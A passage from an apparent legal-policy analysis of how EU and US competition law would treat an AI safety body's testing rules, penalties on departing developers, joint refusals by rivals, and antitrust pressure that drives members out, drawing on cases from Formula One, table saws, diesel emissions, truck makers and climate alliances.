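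The clubs' promoters won in court but did not get their competition. According to LexBlog, UEFA had changed its approval rules in June 2022, well before it lost. The litigation mostly concerned the older rules, so it gives only limited guidance on how severe a penalty may be once a body has published proper criteria.

Courts have been firmer on arbitration. In August 2025, in a case brought by the Belgian football club RFC Seraing, the European Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to check awards of the Court of Arbitration for Sport against the fundamental rules of EU law, including competition law. A safety body may still use arbitrators, but it cannot count on their decisions being final in the EU.

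### Standards that nobody has to follow

Most safety bodies look more like standards organisations than sports federations. The standards chapter of the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors sets out four conditions under which an agreement on a standard will normally raise no problem under Article 101(1). Any interested firm must be able to take part in writing the standard, and the procedure must be transparent. Compliance must be voluntary, and firms must be able to get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

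The condition that compliance stays voluntary protects the right to leave. A firm that can ignore a standard without being penalised can also resign on the same terms, losing only what membership provided. The body may reserve its certificate for products that meet the standard, because customers would learn nothing from a certificate that anyone could use.

The guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts. An agreement that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the Commission will examine its likely effects. It sees a much greater risk if members promise to make only products that comply with the standard, and it may sometimes treat that promise as a restriction by object. It also doubts that a binding standard is usually indispensable, which makes an exemption under Article 101(3) harder to get. It takes a similar view of giving one organisation the exclusive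 right to test for compliance, though it accepts that temporary exclusivity may be justified if the tester has large start-up costs to recover.

An AI safety body's thirty-day testing rule would do little in a race if any member could skip it, but a binding rule falls outside the Commission's safest category. The guidelines offer a partial solution in a separate chapter on sustainability standards. There the Commission accepts that participants may bind themselves, provided that they do not force the standard on others and remain free to exceed it. They must also either have a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent or show that the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

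The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to cover human rights and resilient infrastructure, but it does not list AI safety, so a body would have to argue by analogy. A group of leading developers would certainly exceed the 20 per cent limit on market share, so it would have to show instead that a month's delay did not make its products significantly worse or more expensive. It might be able to show this if customers value the testing.

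The guidelines are much stricter about pressure on third parties. One of their examples of a restriction by object is a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and then presses others not to market products that fail to meet it. Open access to standards also matters, and in 2009 the leading ship-classification societies promised the Commission that they would give outsiders access to their technical standards.

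### Fair procedure and market power in the United States

American law has no close equivalent to the European criteria. Two Supreme Court cases come nearest, and they pull in somewhat different directions.

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. In 1958 he arranged private wire connections with ten member firms, which let him trade with them quickly. A few months later the Exchange told its members to disconnect him. It gave him no warning and refused to say why, and his business suffered badly.

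In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Exchange and its members would ordinarily have committed a group boycott, illegal per se, by collectively cutting the private telephone wires between members and a nonmember broker. Unlike most private bodies, the Exchange had a duty from Congress to regulate its members under the Securities Exchange Act, and some of what it did in performing that duty might escape antitrust law. But the Court would not excuse a decision made without notice or a hearing, since nobody could tell whether the Exchange had been regulating or just hurting an outsider.

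*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned expulsion from a wholesale buying cooperative owned by about a hundred office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. The members expelled Pacific, which sold both retail and wholesale, without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices as before, but it lost its share of the profits.

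A lower court had condemned the expulsion per se because the procedure was unfair. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading the procedural requirement in *Silver* as a product of the securities laws and finding no general antitrust duty to give members a hearing. A court should condemn an expulsion per se only if the cooperative has "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Otherwise the rule of reason applies. A buying club among stationers did not obviously have such power, so the Court sent the case back.

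A small American safety body can therefore expel a member through a flawed procedure without breaking antitrust law, though the member might sue for breach of contract. A powerful body can follow fair procedure throughout and still lose an antitrust case. Fair procedure is still worth having because it helps to show why the body acted, but it protects the body less than it would in Europe.

### Cutting off a developer's computing power

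Suppose a safety body's members are five developers and three cloud companies. The cloud companies sell 75 per cent of the specialised computing power available to rent, and two of them also build models. One developer resigns over the thirty-day rule and releases a model after six days of its own tests. The following week the board, which includes the developer's rivals, orders the cloud companies to stop selling it computing power or lose their certificates, although the rulebook does not mention such a penalty.

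In Europe, the developer would argue that its competitors have agreed to deprive it of something it cannot do without. The board made up the penalty after the event, set no end date for it, and did not ask how dangerous the model was. The order also resembles the Commission's example of pressure on third parties. On the developer's view, the order is a restriction by object, so the body cannot use the public-interest defence, and the threat is unlawful even if no cloud company acts on it.

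The body would reply that courts must interpret restriction by object narrowly. Unlike the ISU and UEFA, which were protecting events they sold, the body sells nothing. It wants the developer to run a test, not to leave the market, and will restore supply as soon as the test is done. Withdrawing a certificate would not protect anybody if customers were happy to use a dangerous model without one. If the body needs an exemption, it would argue that avoiding a disaster benefits the developer's customers as well as everyone else.

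The body would probably lose. Its claim to have no commercial interest is weak because rival developers sit on its board and two of the cloud companies also sell models. Its argument about benefits is stronger, but it would need evidence that this model was dangerous, and it never looked for any. Even a court that did not find a restriction by object would ask why the board cut off all of the developer's computing power, including the power used for harmless products.

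In an American court, the developer would start with *Silver*, where a private body also told its members to cut off an outside firm. The AI body is in a worse position than the Exchange was, because Congress has given it no duty to regulate. Its members also have 75 per cent of the supply, so they look like the kind of powerful group that could still be condemned per se after *Northwest Wholesale*.

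The body's best reply is that the developer can rent from the other 25 per cent or build its own data centres, so the members do not control something essential. It would ask the court to apply the rule of reason because nobody has much experience of safety boycotts in AI, and the court might agree. The body would then have to explain how the order helped competition, and a lower risk of disaster may not count as helping competition. It would probably lose here too, though perhaps after a longer trial.

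A more careful body could have published its penalty a year earlier. The penalty would be limited to cloud companies refusing to run a named model, and it would apply only if that model had skipped or failed a test for specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Any competent laboratory could carry out the test. A panel without ties to developers would decide each case within fourteen days, and the developer could challenge the decision in an ordinary court.

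These changes would help the body much more in Europe than in the United States. They meet most of the criteria in the December 2023 judgments and give the body a real chance of using the public-interest defence, although the Commission's dislike of pressure on third parties would remain a serious obstacle. In the United States, the members would still control 75 per cent of the supply. Narrower terms would make the order look more reasonable, but safety would still not count as a benefit to competition.

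The body would be safer if it published its test results and left each cloud company to decide for itself. A company that independently refuses to run an untested model has made no agreement, though a dominant one that also sells a competing model could face a claim of abusing its position. The decisions would have to be genuinely separate. If all three companies cut the developer off the morning after a board meeting, a court might well infer an agreement. Legislation would avoid that difficulty, since cloud companies that stop hosting untested models only because the law requires it are not carrying out an agreement.

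## When rivals leave or refuse together

A developer that leaves a safety body on its own seldom breaks competition law, but rivals that agree to leave or stay out together may. Courts have said little about when an agreement between rivals to refuse a safety measure is unlawful. The closest cases concern smog, diesel exhaust, table saws and plastic pipe, and in most of them the parties settled or the claim expired before a judge reached the main question.

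### A firm acting alone

The American rule comes from *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate told its dealers what prices to charge for its soap and stopped supplying those who charged less. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, provided it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. By the same reasoning, a developer may threaten to resign from a safety body unless the body drops its thirty-day testing rule, and may then carry out the threat.

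The developer loses this protection if it first gets a rival to promise to follow. Meta and xAI seem to have kept the protection in 2025. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but each gave its own reasons, and nothing public suggests that they had agreed to refuse.

A dominant company's refusal to deal can be unlawful because of Colgate's condition about monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. The rival's share of the local market fell from about 20 per cent to 11. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had no convincing business reason for giving up those sales. But in 2004 the Court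 described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under Section 2, so few claimants can rely on it.

Suppose a developer with 80 per cent of sales leaves a safety body that pools its members' test data. If it leaves because a month's delay loses it customers, it has an ordinary business reason, and *Aspen* is little help to the remaining members. They would have a better case if the developer also refused to sell them its data at any price and they could not get their models certified without that data. European law is somewhat stricter. The European Court of Justice says that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, and European judges have been readier to make such firms keep dealing with rivals. Even there, the strongest objection would be to the developer cutting off its rivals, though leaving the body would probably be lawful by itself.

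### The Formula One revolt of 2009

In 2009, Formula One teams openly threatened to leave together. That April, the FIA, the sport's regulator, had proposed an optional spending cap of £40 million a year from 2010. Teams that accepted it would get more freedom in designing their cars. According to F1Technical's *FIA analysis of its dispute with FOTA*, the FIA argued that the sport could have freedom to innovate or freedom to spend without limit, but not both.

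The car makers were spending far more than the cap. According to *The FIA responds* (2009), the FIA estimated that five of them could save a total of €1–1.5 billion a year by cutting their budgets from €400–500 million each to €200 million. The European car makers' association still rejected the FIA's cost-cutting measures.

On 18 June eight teams announced that they were preparing a new series. *F1 teams set to form breakaway series* (2009) lists them as BMW-Sauber, Brawn, Ferrari, McLaren-Mercedes, Red Bull, Renault, Toro Rosso and Toyota. They included the teams of all five car makers then in the sport. Only Williams and Force India stayed with the FIA.

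The FIA replied the next day in a statement reprinted in *The FIA goes legal* (2009). It accused the teams of interfering with contracts and of "a grave violation of competition law", and promised to sue. It singled out Ferrari, which had a contract with the FIA until 2012. Ferrari argued that the contract no longer bound it, according to DW. Autosport's *Ferrari stays silent on FIA's legal threat* reported that the team declined to comment on the threat but pointed out that it had already gone to court over the 2010 rules. In May, a Paris court had refused to block those rules.

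The FIA and the teams settled on 24 June, six days after the teams' announcement. The teams called off their breakaway, and the FIA accepted their proposals for 2010. Max Mosley, the FIA's president, would not stand for re-election. Pitpass' *Ferrari issues a statement* (2009) quotes Ferrari as saying it wanted to avoid "continual changes decided on by one person alone". Formula One had no binding cost cap until 2021.

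No court ruled on the competition claim, and the FIA's short statement did not explain it. The FIA could have argued that eight competitors, including most of the sport's famous names, had agreed not to race for it until it changed a rule. The FIA could hardly run a championship with only the other two. The trial lawyers in the District of Columbia had broken American law in much the same way, by jointly refusing work until the District raised their fees.

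The teams had a better defence than the lawyers did. No team can hold a race on its own, so a new series needs an agreement among competitors. A second series would also have given circuits and broadcasters more choice. The FIA had promised the European Commission in 2001 to make it easier for manufacturers to join other series. Since the *European Superleague* judgment of 2023, a governing body has needed proper criteria before it can punish a breakaway. The cap also restricted competition between the teams, so opposing it did not obviously harm competition.

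A court would probably have considered the plan to race elsewhere separately from the refusal to race for the FIA. Competitors are usually allowed to launch a joint product and to promise not to leave it while it gets started. Signed contracts with circuits and a broadcaster would therefore have helped the teams, as evidence that they really planned to race elsewhere. Emails showing that nobody meant to do so would have hurt them badly, because their only agreement would then have been a refusal to deal.

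If the teams were sincere about starting a rival series, the FIA would probably have lost its competition claim, though it might have won on Ferrari's contract. Developers that jointly announce a rival safety body would be in a similar position, which would give them a legal reason to actually build it. But the Formula One dispute was mainly about money, and a judge might be less sympathetic to a joint refusal to accept a safety requirement such as a crash test.

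### Car makers and smog

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had worked together to delay pollution-control devices, starting as early as 1953. The federal government had encouraged the companies to develop these devices together, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

Part of the case concerned a 1955 agreement among the companies to share their patents on pollution controls. Sharing patents spreads good ideas, but a company that has to give each invention to its rivals gains little by inventing first. The department also alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete in installing the controls or in buying patents from outsiders.

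The companies settled in October 1969 by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved it in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), noting that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment. Several states and cities wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them sue for triple damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and the approved decree contained no admission.

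The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their pollution technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The ban on a united front is the most useful part for a safety body, because a regulator that gets the same answer from every company cannot easily tell whether a safety measure is impossible or the companies just don't want it.

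The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later replaced the decree with its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which would last five years. The companies could now send regulators a joint statement and carry out lawful joint research. They still could not agree to delay installing a device or agree not to file individual statements.

The decree shows what the Justice Department considered illegal, but no court found that the companies had broken the law. Private lawsuits did not resolve that question either. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

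### Diesel cars that could have been cleaner

In a similar case, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group admitted colluding over technology that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and settled with the European Commission. In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875,189,000. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

Engineers from rival German carmakers had met for years to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can run cleaner, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies reached an understanding on tank sizes and refill distances, and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, the EU's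 competition commissioner, as saying that they "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required".

Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) describes this as the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development. Because the case was novel, the Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent, a discount Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* also reports.

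Competitors can still work together on cleaner technology if this helps competition, as Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* points out. For example, the Commission did not object to the companies standardising the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank. A standard opening makes every car easier to refill, whereas a shared limit on cleaning prevents buyers from choosing a cleaner car.

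Obeying the law was therefore no defence. Two AI developers could meet every legal duty and still infringe Article 101 by agreeing that neither would test for longer than the law requires. A safety body that requires thirty days of testing should also word the rule as a minimum, so that a member is free to test for ninety.

### The saw that stops

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a table saw that detects contact with skin and stops the blade, so the user gets a small nick instead of a serious injury. His company, SawStop, offered licences to the big saw makers for about 8 per cent of the wholesale price. Several were interested, and Ryobi reached a preliminary agreement, but by June 2002 they had all withdrawn.

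SawStop sued in 2014, alleging that the saw makers had met in October 2001, during their trade association's annual meeting, and agreed that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would, and that they then chose not to adopt it. Their alleged motive was to protect themselves from lawsuits. If one large manufacturer sold the safer saw, people injured by the others' saws could point to it in court, but as long as none did, the manufacturers could all keep arguing that the technology was not viable.

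In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit allowed SawStop's boycott claim to proceed against the main manufacturers. Their refusals at about the same time were not enough to show an agreement, since each might have turned down an expensive and unproven device for its own reasons. But SawStop had also alleged a meeting with named participants, a shared motive, a plan to avoid leaving a paper trail, and defendants who together held 85 per cent of the market. One of the three judges dissented on this point, complaining that the majority had made "mere communication the touchstone of liability".

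SawStop had also asked Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private standards organisation, to require the technology on every table saw. A UL panel rejected the proposal, and SawStop claimed that the manufacturers controlled the panel and had voted as a bloc. The judges dismissed this part of the case because SawStop had not alleged that anyone had subverted UL's normal procedures. The vote also had not kept SawStop's own saws off the market.

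The saw makers could therefore vote against a safety requirement with little legal risk, but they had to defend themselves against the claim that they had agreed not to buy the device. The judges did not decide whether such a boycott would be illegal per se, because the saw makers had barely argued the point.

The courts never answered the question. In June 2016, the Supreme Court refused to hear the manufacturers' appeal, according to Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost*. In 2018, the same three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* that SawStop had sued too late.

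An antitrust claimant normally has four years to sue. SawStop said it learned of the 2001 vote only in 2010, when a former Ryobi engineer testified about it in another case. The judges found that SawStop had known enough by December 2003, when the manufacturers gave public notice of a joint venture to develop similar technology. Gass told a newspaper in 2004 that the saw makers were colluding, and he consulted antitrust lawyers in 2006.

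By 2018 the vote also looked a little less sinister than it had in SawStop's complaint, because the judges now described an agreement to work against SawStop's device by pooling test data and developing a rival. Competitors are often allowed to do research together, so the outcome of a trial might have depended on whether the manufacturers meant to build the rival device or were using it as an excuse for not buying SawStop's.

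### Packing a vote

Voting is a weaker safeguard when companies can recruit the voters. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether the code should approve plastic conduit, the pipe that carries wiring through a building. Before the vote, the steel conduit industry recruited 230 people to join the association and oppose the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

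A maker of plastic conduit sued Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, and won a jury award of $3.8 million, before the usual tripling of antitrust damages. The association's board had concluded that the steel companies circumvented its rules without breaking them, but the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The Court accepted that private safety standards can do a great deal of good, but only if the procedure for setting them stops members from biasing the result for commercial reasons.

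A developer might pay its contractors and resellers to join an AI safety body a week before the thirty-day rule comes up for renewal. A waiting period before new members can vote would prevent this with almost no downside.

Competition law may not prevent companies from packing a vote to weaken a testing rule, however, because it protects competitors who lose sales better than it protects safety rules. The plastic conduit maker won because the vote had shut its product out of buildings. Weakening a testing rule would not shut out anyone's product, so a court might compare such a vote with UL's refusal to require SawStop's technology.

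### Going to the government together

Competitors in the United States may jointly ask the government for almost anything, including a law that ruins their rivals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned publicly for laws that would hurt truckers, partly through groups that only appeared to be independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Antitrust Act did not apply, even if the railways wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors. It reasoned that applying the Act would punish people for telling the government what they wanted.

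This immunity protects the most direct form of bypass. For example, Meta and Nvidia both opposed the executive order that would have backed an AI standards body. There is no public evidence that they coordinated, but they could lawfully have lobbied against it together.

The immunity does not cover sham petitions. Since a 1993 case about film copyrights, a lawsuit has counted as a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and the plaintiff's real aim is to hurt a competitor through the litigation process itself. Few lawsuits meet both conditions, so a developer that sued a safety body on a weak but arguable theory would probably keep its immunity.

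The immunity also doesn't cover every attempt to influence a private body. Allied Tube argued that it was really petitioning governments, because so many of them adopt the electrical code as written. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association had no official authority and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. A developer that packed a vote in a private AI body would have the same difficulty, even if Congress had promised to copy the body's rules into law.

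The limit on economic pressure is the one most likely to matter for a walkout. The trial lawyers argued that they too were petitioning the government, since the District paid them. They lost because they had used a boycott to get what they wanted. Similarly, several developers could jointly ask Congress to overrule a safety body, but they could not safely agree to withhold their models from federal agencies until Congress did so.

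### Two developers that refuse to join

These cases suggest, as a rough rule, that rivals may argue, vote and lobby together against a safety measure, and may build an alternative together, but that they run a legal risk once they promise each other not to adopt the measure.

Suppose two developers, with 40 and 25 per cent of sales, publish a joint statement that they will not join a new safety body because they consider its thirty-day rule arbitrary. Much of the 2015 saw judgment concerned whether the refusals suggested an agreement. Here the developers have signed an agreement, so a court could turn directly to its effect on competition.

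The developers have a good defence. The safety body is itself an agreement among competitors to delay their products, and developers that stay out can release theirs sooner. A court wary of cartels would be reluctant to condemn two firms for declining to join an agreement that resembles one.

But developers can also compete to be trusted. If one of the two joined, cautious customers might move to it, and the other would have to join too or explain why not. If both promise not to join, they remove that pressure, much as the alleged all-or-none decision did for the saw makers. Since the two developers have 65 per cent of the market, customers who want a certified model would have limited choice.

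The rule of thumb does not quite settle this case, because rivals who say "we will not join" may be stating a shared opinion or making a mutual promise. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the developers would probably win if each remained free to change its mind. A promise not to join without the other's consent would be much harder to defend. If the European Commission found that the developers had also agreed to do no more than the law required, it might go further and treat the agreement as a restriction by object.

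Fairly small changes in what the developers do would alter the risk.

| What the two developers do | Legal risk | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Each refuses separately, after reading the other's public statement | Low | Colgate |
| They publish a joint critique, and each then decides for itself | Low | The UL vote on table saws |
| They jointly ask Congress to overrule the body | Low in the United States | The railways' campaign |
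| They announce a rival body with its own tests | Moderate, and lower if it really opens | Formula One |
| Each promises to stay out unless the other joins | High | The alleged saw boycott |
| They agree not to test for longer than the law requires | High, especially in Europe | Diesel exhaust |
| They agree not to supply customers who ask for the body's certificate | High | The trial lawyers |

Even an unlawful refusal might go unpunished in the United States unless the government sued. A private claimant must show an injury caused by reduced competition, and a person hurt by an unsafe model would usually have a different kind of injury. The safety body could complain that it had lost two members' fees, but that loss alone would not show harm to competition. The best-placed claimant might be a company in SawStop's position, such as a testing laboratory whose services the two developers had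 agreed not to buy. It would have four years to sue, and a public announcement would probably start that period immediately.

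## When antitrust pressure drives members out

Competition law can break up a safety body even if no court applies it. Officials, or members who dislike the rules, can argue that the rules are an illegal agreement between competitors. Leaving then becomes the cautious choice, and a firm that wanted to leave anyway can cite legal advice as its reason. Most of the evidence comes from environmental agreements, which American officials attacked on antitrust grounds several times between 2019 and 2025.

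### From a letter to a collapse

The pressure usually starts with a letter or a demand for documents. Answering it is expensive, but members worry more about a later lawsuit. Under US antitrust law, each party to an illegal agreement can be liable for three times the total harm the agreement caused, and cannot make the other parties contribute. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to pursue the members that can pay the most.

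Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a court will find that a standards body's rules caused $3 billion of harm and award triple damages of $9 billion. A leading developer that might have to pay the full amount has an expected loss of $450 million if it stays. A small developer worth $500 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $25 million.

If L is the expected legal cost that a developer avoids by leaving, the leaving inequality becomes

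c + (1 − q)g + L > qD + x

With the original figures, the leading developer stayed because it expected to gain $260 million and lose $700 million by leaving. An L of $450 million raises the gain to $710 million, so the developer leaves, even though nobody has shown that the rules are illegal.

This somewhat overstates the effect, because a firm that leaves is still liable for what it did as a member. L includes only the risk from future membership. A letter should therefore have the most effect on a young body, whose members can still leave before they have done much together.

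Once the largest member leaves, the remaining members have one fewer rich firm to share the cost of a settlement, and the standards body is less useful. They may leave too, or weaken the rules until nobody has much reason to sue.

### The car makers who kept their deal

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration was planning for the whole country. ICLE (2020) puts their combined share of the US car market at about 30 per cent. The administration called the deal a "PR stunt", according to The Japan Times (2020).

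The Justice Department raised antitrust concerns in August and formally demanded information from the companies late in the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. closes antitrust probe of automakers over emissions deal*. PYMNTS's *DOJ drops antitrust probe of auto makers in CA emissions deal* reports that officials questioned whether the companies had agreed on the outlines of the deal among themselves, rather than each dealing separately with California. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 after concluding that the companies had not broken antitrust law.

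California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the inquiry an attempt "to prevent more automakers from joining", and it may have discouraged some. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration that autumn in litigation over California's powers, though they could have had other reasons. But none of the four left, and Volvo joined them when the companies signed final agreements in August 2020.

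The deal probably survived because its members wanted it. It gave them limits they could plan around, less strict than California's existing ones, while nobody knew whether the state or the federal government would win in court. The legal threat was also fairly weak and lasted only about five months.

### The truck makers and California

The Clean Truck Partnership covered far more of its market. Daimler Truck, International, PACCAR and Volvo sell about 99 per cent of heavy-duty trucks in the United States. In 2022 their trade association sued the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, for giving them less than four years' notice of new emissions limits. CARB wanted to avoid more lawsuits, and the two sides announced the partnership in July 2023 after nine months of negotiation.

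CARB offered the truck makers more time and closer alignment with federal standards. In return they promised not to challenge its rules and to meet them in California "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over its authority. The rules included a requirement that all new medium and heavy trucks sold in the state produce zero emissions from model year 2036.

California needs a federal waiver to enforce its own vehicle standards. CARB withdrew its waiver request for the 2036 requirement in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. On 12 June Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling the waivers for California's other main truck rules.

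The partnership then collapsed within a week. On 7 August the Justice Department told three of the truck makers to stop complying, because federal law overrode California's rules. In letters on 10 August, the makers told the FTC, which was investigating them under antitrust law, that the agreement had become unenforceable. They sued CARB the next day, and the FTC closed its investigation on 12 August.

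In return, the truck makers promised the FTC in writing that each would decide independently what to sell and would never try to enforce the partnership against the others (FTC, *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation*, 2025). They also promised not to sign another such agreement with a state if competitors could enforce it, or if it would bind them even where the state lacked authority. Daimler Truck North America (2025) agreed to confirm its compliance every year for seven years.

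The FTC got lasting promises without proving its case to a judge, and it expressly left open whether the companies had broken the law. Its statement also led the law firm Paul Weiss, in *Statement provides guidance on certain circumstances that could draw FTC scrutiny*, to advise firms in sustainability collaborations outside trucking to reassess the antitrust risk of taking part.

CARB sued the truck makers for breach of contract on 27 October 2025, asking a state court to make them keep their promises. The suit undercut CARB's position in the truck makers' own case, where it had argued that they needed no protection because they had already left the partnership unharmed. Four days later, in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California cited the new lawsuit as proof that they did need protection. The judge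 barred CARB from enforcing the partnership while the case continues. She relied on the supremacy of federal law and did not decide any antitrust question.

In 2026, both sides asked the court to rule without a trial. CARB argues that Congress cancelled the waivers unlawfully, according to Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*. Congress's watchdog had earlier concluded that such waivers are not rules that Congress can cancel by this procedure. In September 2026, a federal court in Washington ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to stop reclassifying other California waivers as rules, according to the California Attorney General's office (2026).

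That order helps CARB's argument but does not restore the truck waivers. In October the federal government was still urging the judge in the truck case to strike down California's efforts (Chiem, 2026, *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules*). If CARB wins, most of its rules could bind the truck makers by law again and the partnership would matter much less, though the 2036 requirement would still have no waiver.

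### Did the truck agreement restrict output?

The FTC had a serious argument, because companies that together held nearly the whole market had signed one document that capped sales of some products and set emissions limits that would restrict others. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) called it an agreement to reduce the output of trucks with internal combustion engines. If rivals had agreed to the same caps in private, courts would probably have held them illegal per se.

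The companies' best defence was that California wanted the caps. Under the state-action doctrine, US antitrust law does not apply to a restraint that a state has clearly adopted as its own policy and actively supervises. The FTC replied that the truck makers had promised to obey the rules even if CARB had no power to impose them, a promise FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision". The FTC also objected that a truck maker might try to enforce the document against a rival, and that California's voters had no obvious way to change it.

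Daimler said that the partnership had never affected the prices or supply of trucks, and had let it sell diesel trucks that California's rules would otherwise have kept off the market. Daimler had a motive to defend the partnership, since it wrote this to end an investigation. But the court found that the agreement contained no penalties or means of enforcement, which weakens the concern that rivals would enforce it against one another. The FTC's evidence of fewer engines and higher prices also concerned California's regulations, not the partnership.

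The dispute depends on what would have happened without the agreement. While California could enforce its rules, the truck makers had to follow them anyway, so an agreement that softened them probably meant more diesel trucks. Once California lost its waivers, a continuing promise to obey the same rules would have been a cap that competitors imposed on themselves. The FTC's case was therefore strongest against the Dead Hand Provision, but the FTC took no position on whether that provision had ever come into force.

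### The climate alliances

In 2020 and 2021, asset managers, banks and insurers each formed an alliance whose members promised to cut the emissions they financed or insured to net zero by 2050. Members set their own targets within common guidelines. The asset managers' and banks' alliances later lost their largest American members, and the insurers' alliance lost the members with large American businesses.

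| Alliance | Legal pressure | Large members that left, in order | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | A letter from 23 state attorneys general in May 2023 | Munich Re, Zurich and Hannover Re, then Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz | It dropped compulsory targets in July 2023, and a discussion forum replaced it in 2024 |
| Banks | Demands for documents from 19 attorneys general to six US banks in October 2022 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, then HSBC, Barclays and UBS | It loosened its temperature goal in April 2025 and closed that October |
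| Asset managers | State inquiries, then *Texas v. BlackRock* in November 2024 | Vanguard in December 2022, BlackRock in January 2025 | It suspended its work in January 2025 and later loosened its commitment |

The attorneys general, all Republicans, told the insurers that their joint targets were raising the cost of insurance and fuel. This is plausible, because if most large insurers agree to cover fewer oil projects, oil companies will pay more for cover and may drill less. The alliance replied that each insurer chose its own targets and remained free to insure anyone it liked. That is a good answer if members really chose alone, but it is weaker if the common guidelines pushed them all in the same direction.

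Members also used antitrust law to bargain. In September 2022 several big US banks reportedly threatened to leave the umbrella group for the alliances, citing the legal risk of tougher fossil fuel rules from Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign. The umbrella group soon stopped requiring members to work with the campaign, and the banks stayed for another two years.

### Texas v. BlackRock

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street on 27 November 2024. The three asset managers hold shares in competing coal companies, including a combined stake of about 30 per cent in Peabody Energy. The states allege that the asset managers used these holdings to press the companies to produce less coal, and that this raised energy prices. They sued under the Sherman Act and under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits buying shares where the effect may be to lessen competition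 substantially.

The states treat membership of the climate alliances as evidence of a common plan. The asset managers reply that they hold coal shares mainly because their funds track an index, and that each decides for itself how to vote. In May 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department supported the states in a joint filing. That August a federal judge let nearly all the claims go ahead. Judges at this stage assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the managers had made an agreement or that one had reduced coal output.

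Vanguard had left the asset managers' alliance almost two years before the states sued the firm. Resigning may reduce a firm's future risk, but a complaint can still cite what the firm promised as a member. The case could also worry a technology company that owns shares in several AI developers and urges them all to delay their models.

### How much of this was antitrust?

The evidence for an antitrust effect is strongest for the insurers. Munich Re named antitrust risk as its reason when it left at the end of March 2023, four months before members had to publish their first targets. The attorneys general wrote on 15 May, and Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz had all left within ten days. Aviva and Generali, two founding members with much less American business, stayed. This is roughly what one would expect if insurers feared US lawsuits, though American business also exposed them to political retaliation.

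The banks are harder to explain this way. The six American banks received demands for documents in October 2022 but left only between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025. Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and Texas sued the asset managers three weeks later, so the timing doesn't show whether the banks left out of fear of legal action or out of political caution. JPMorgan, the largest of the six, left last, which does not fit the idea that legal risk drives out the largest members first.

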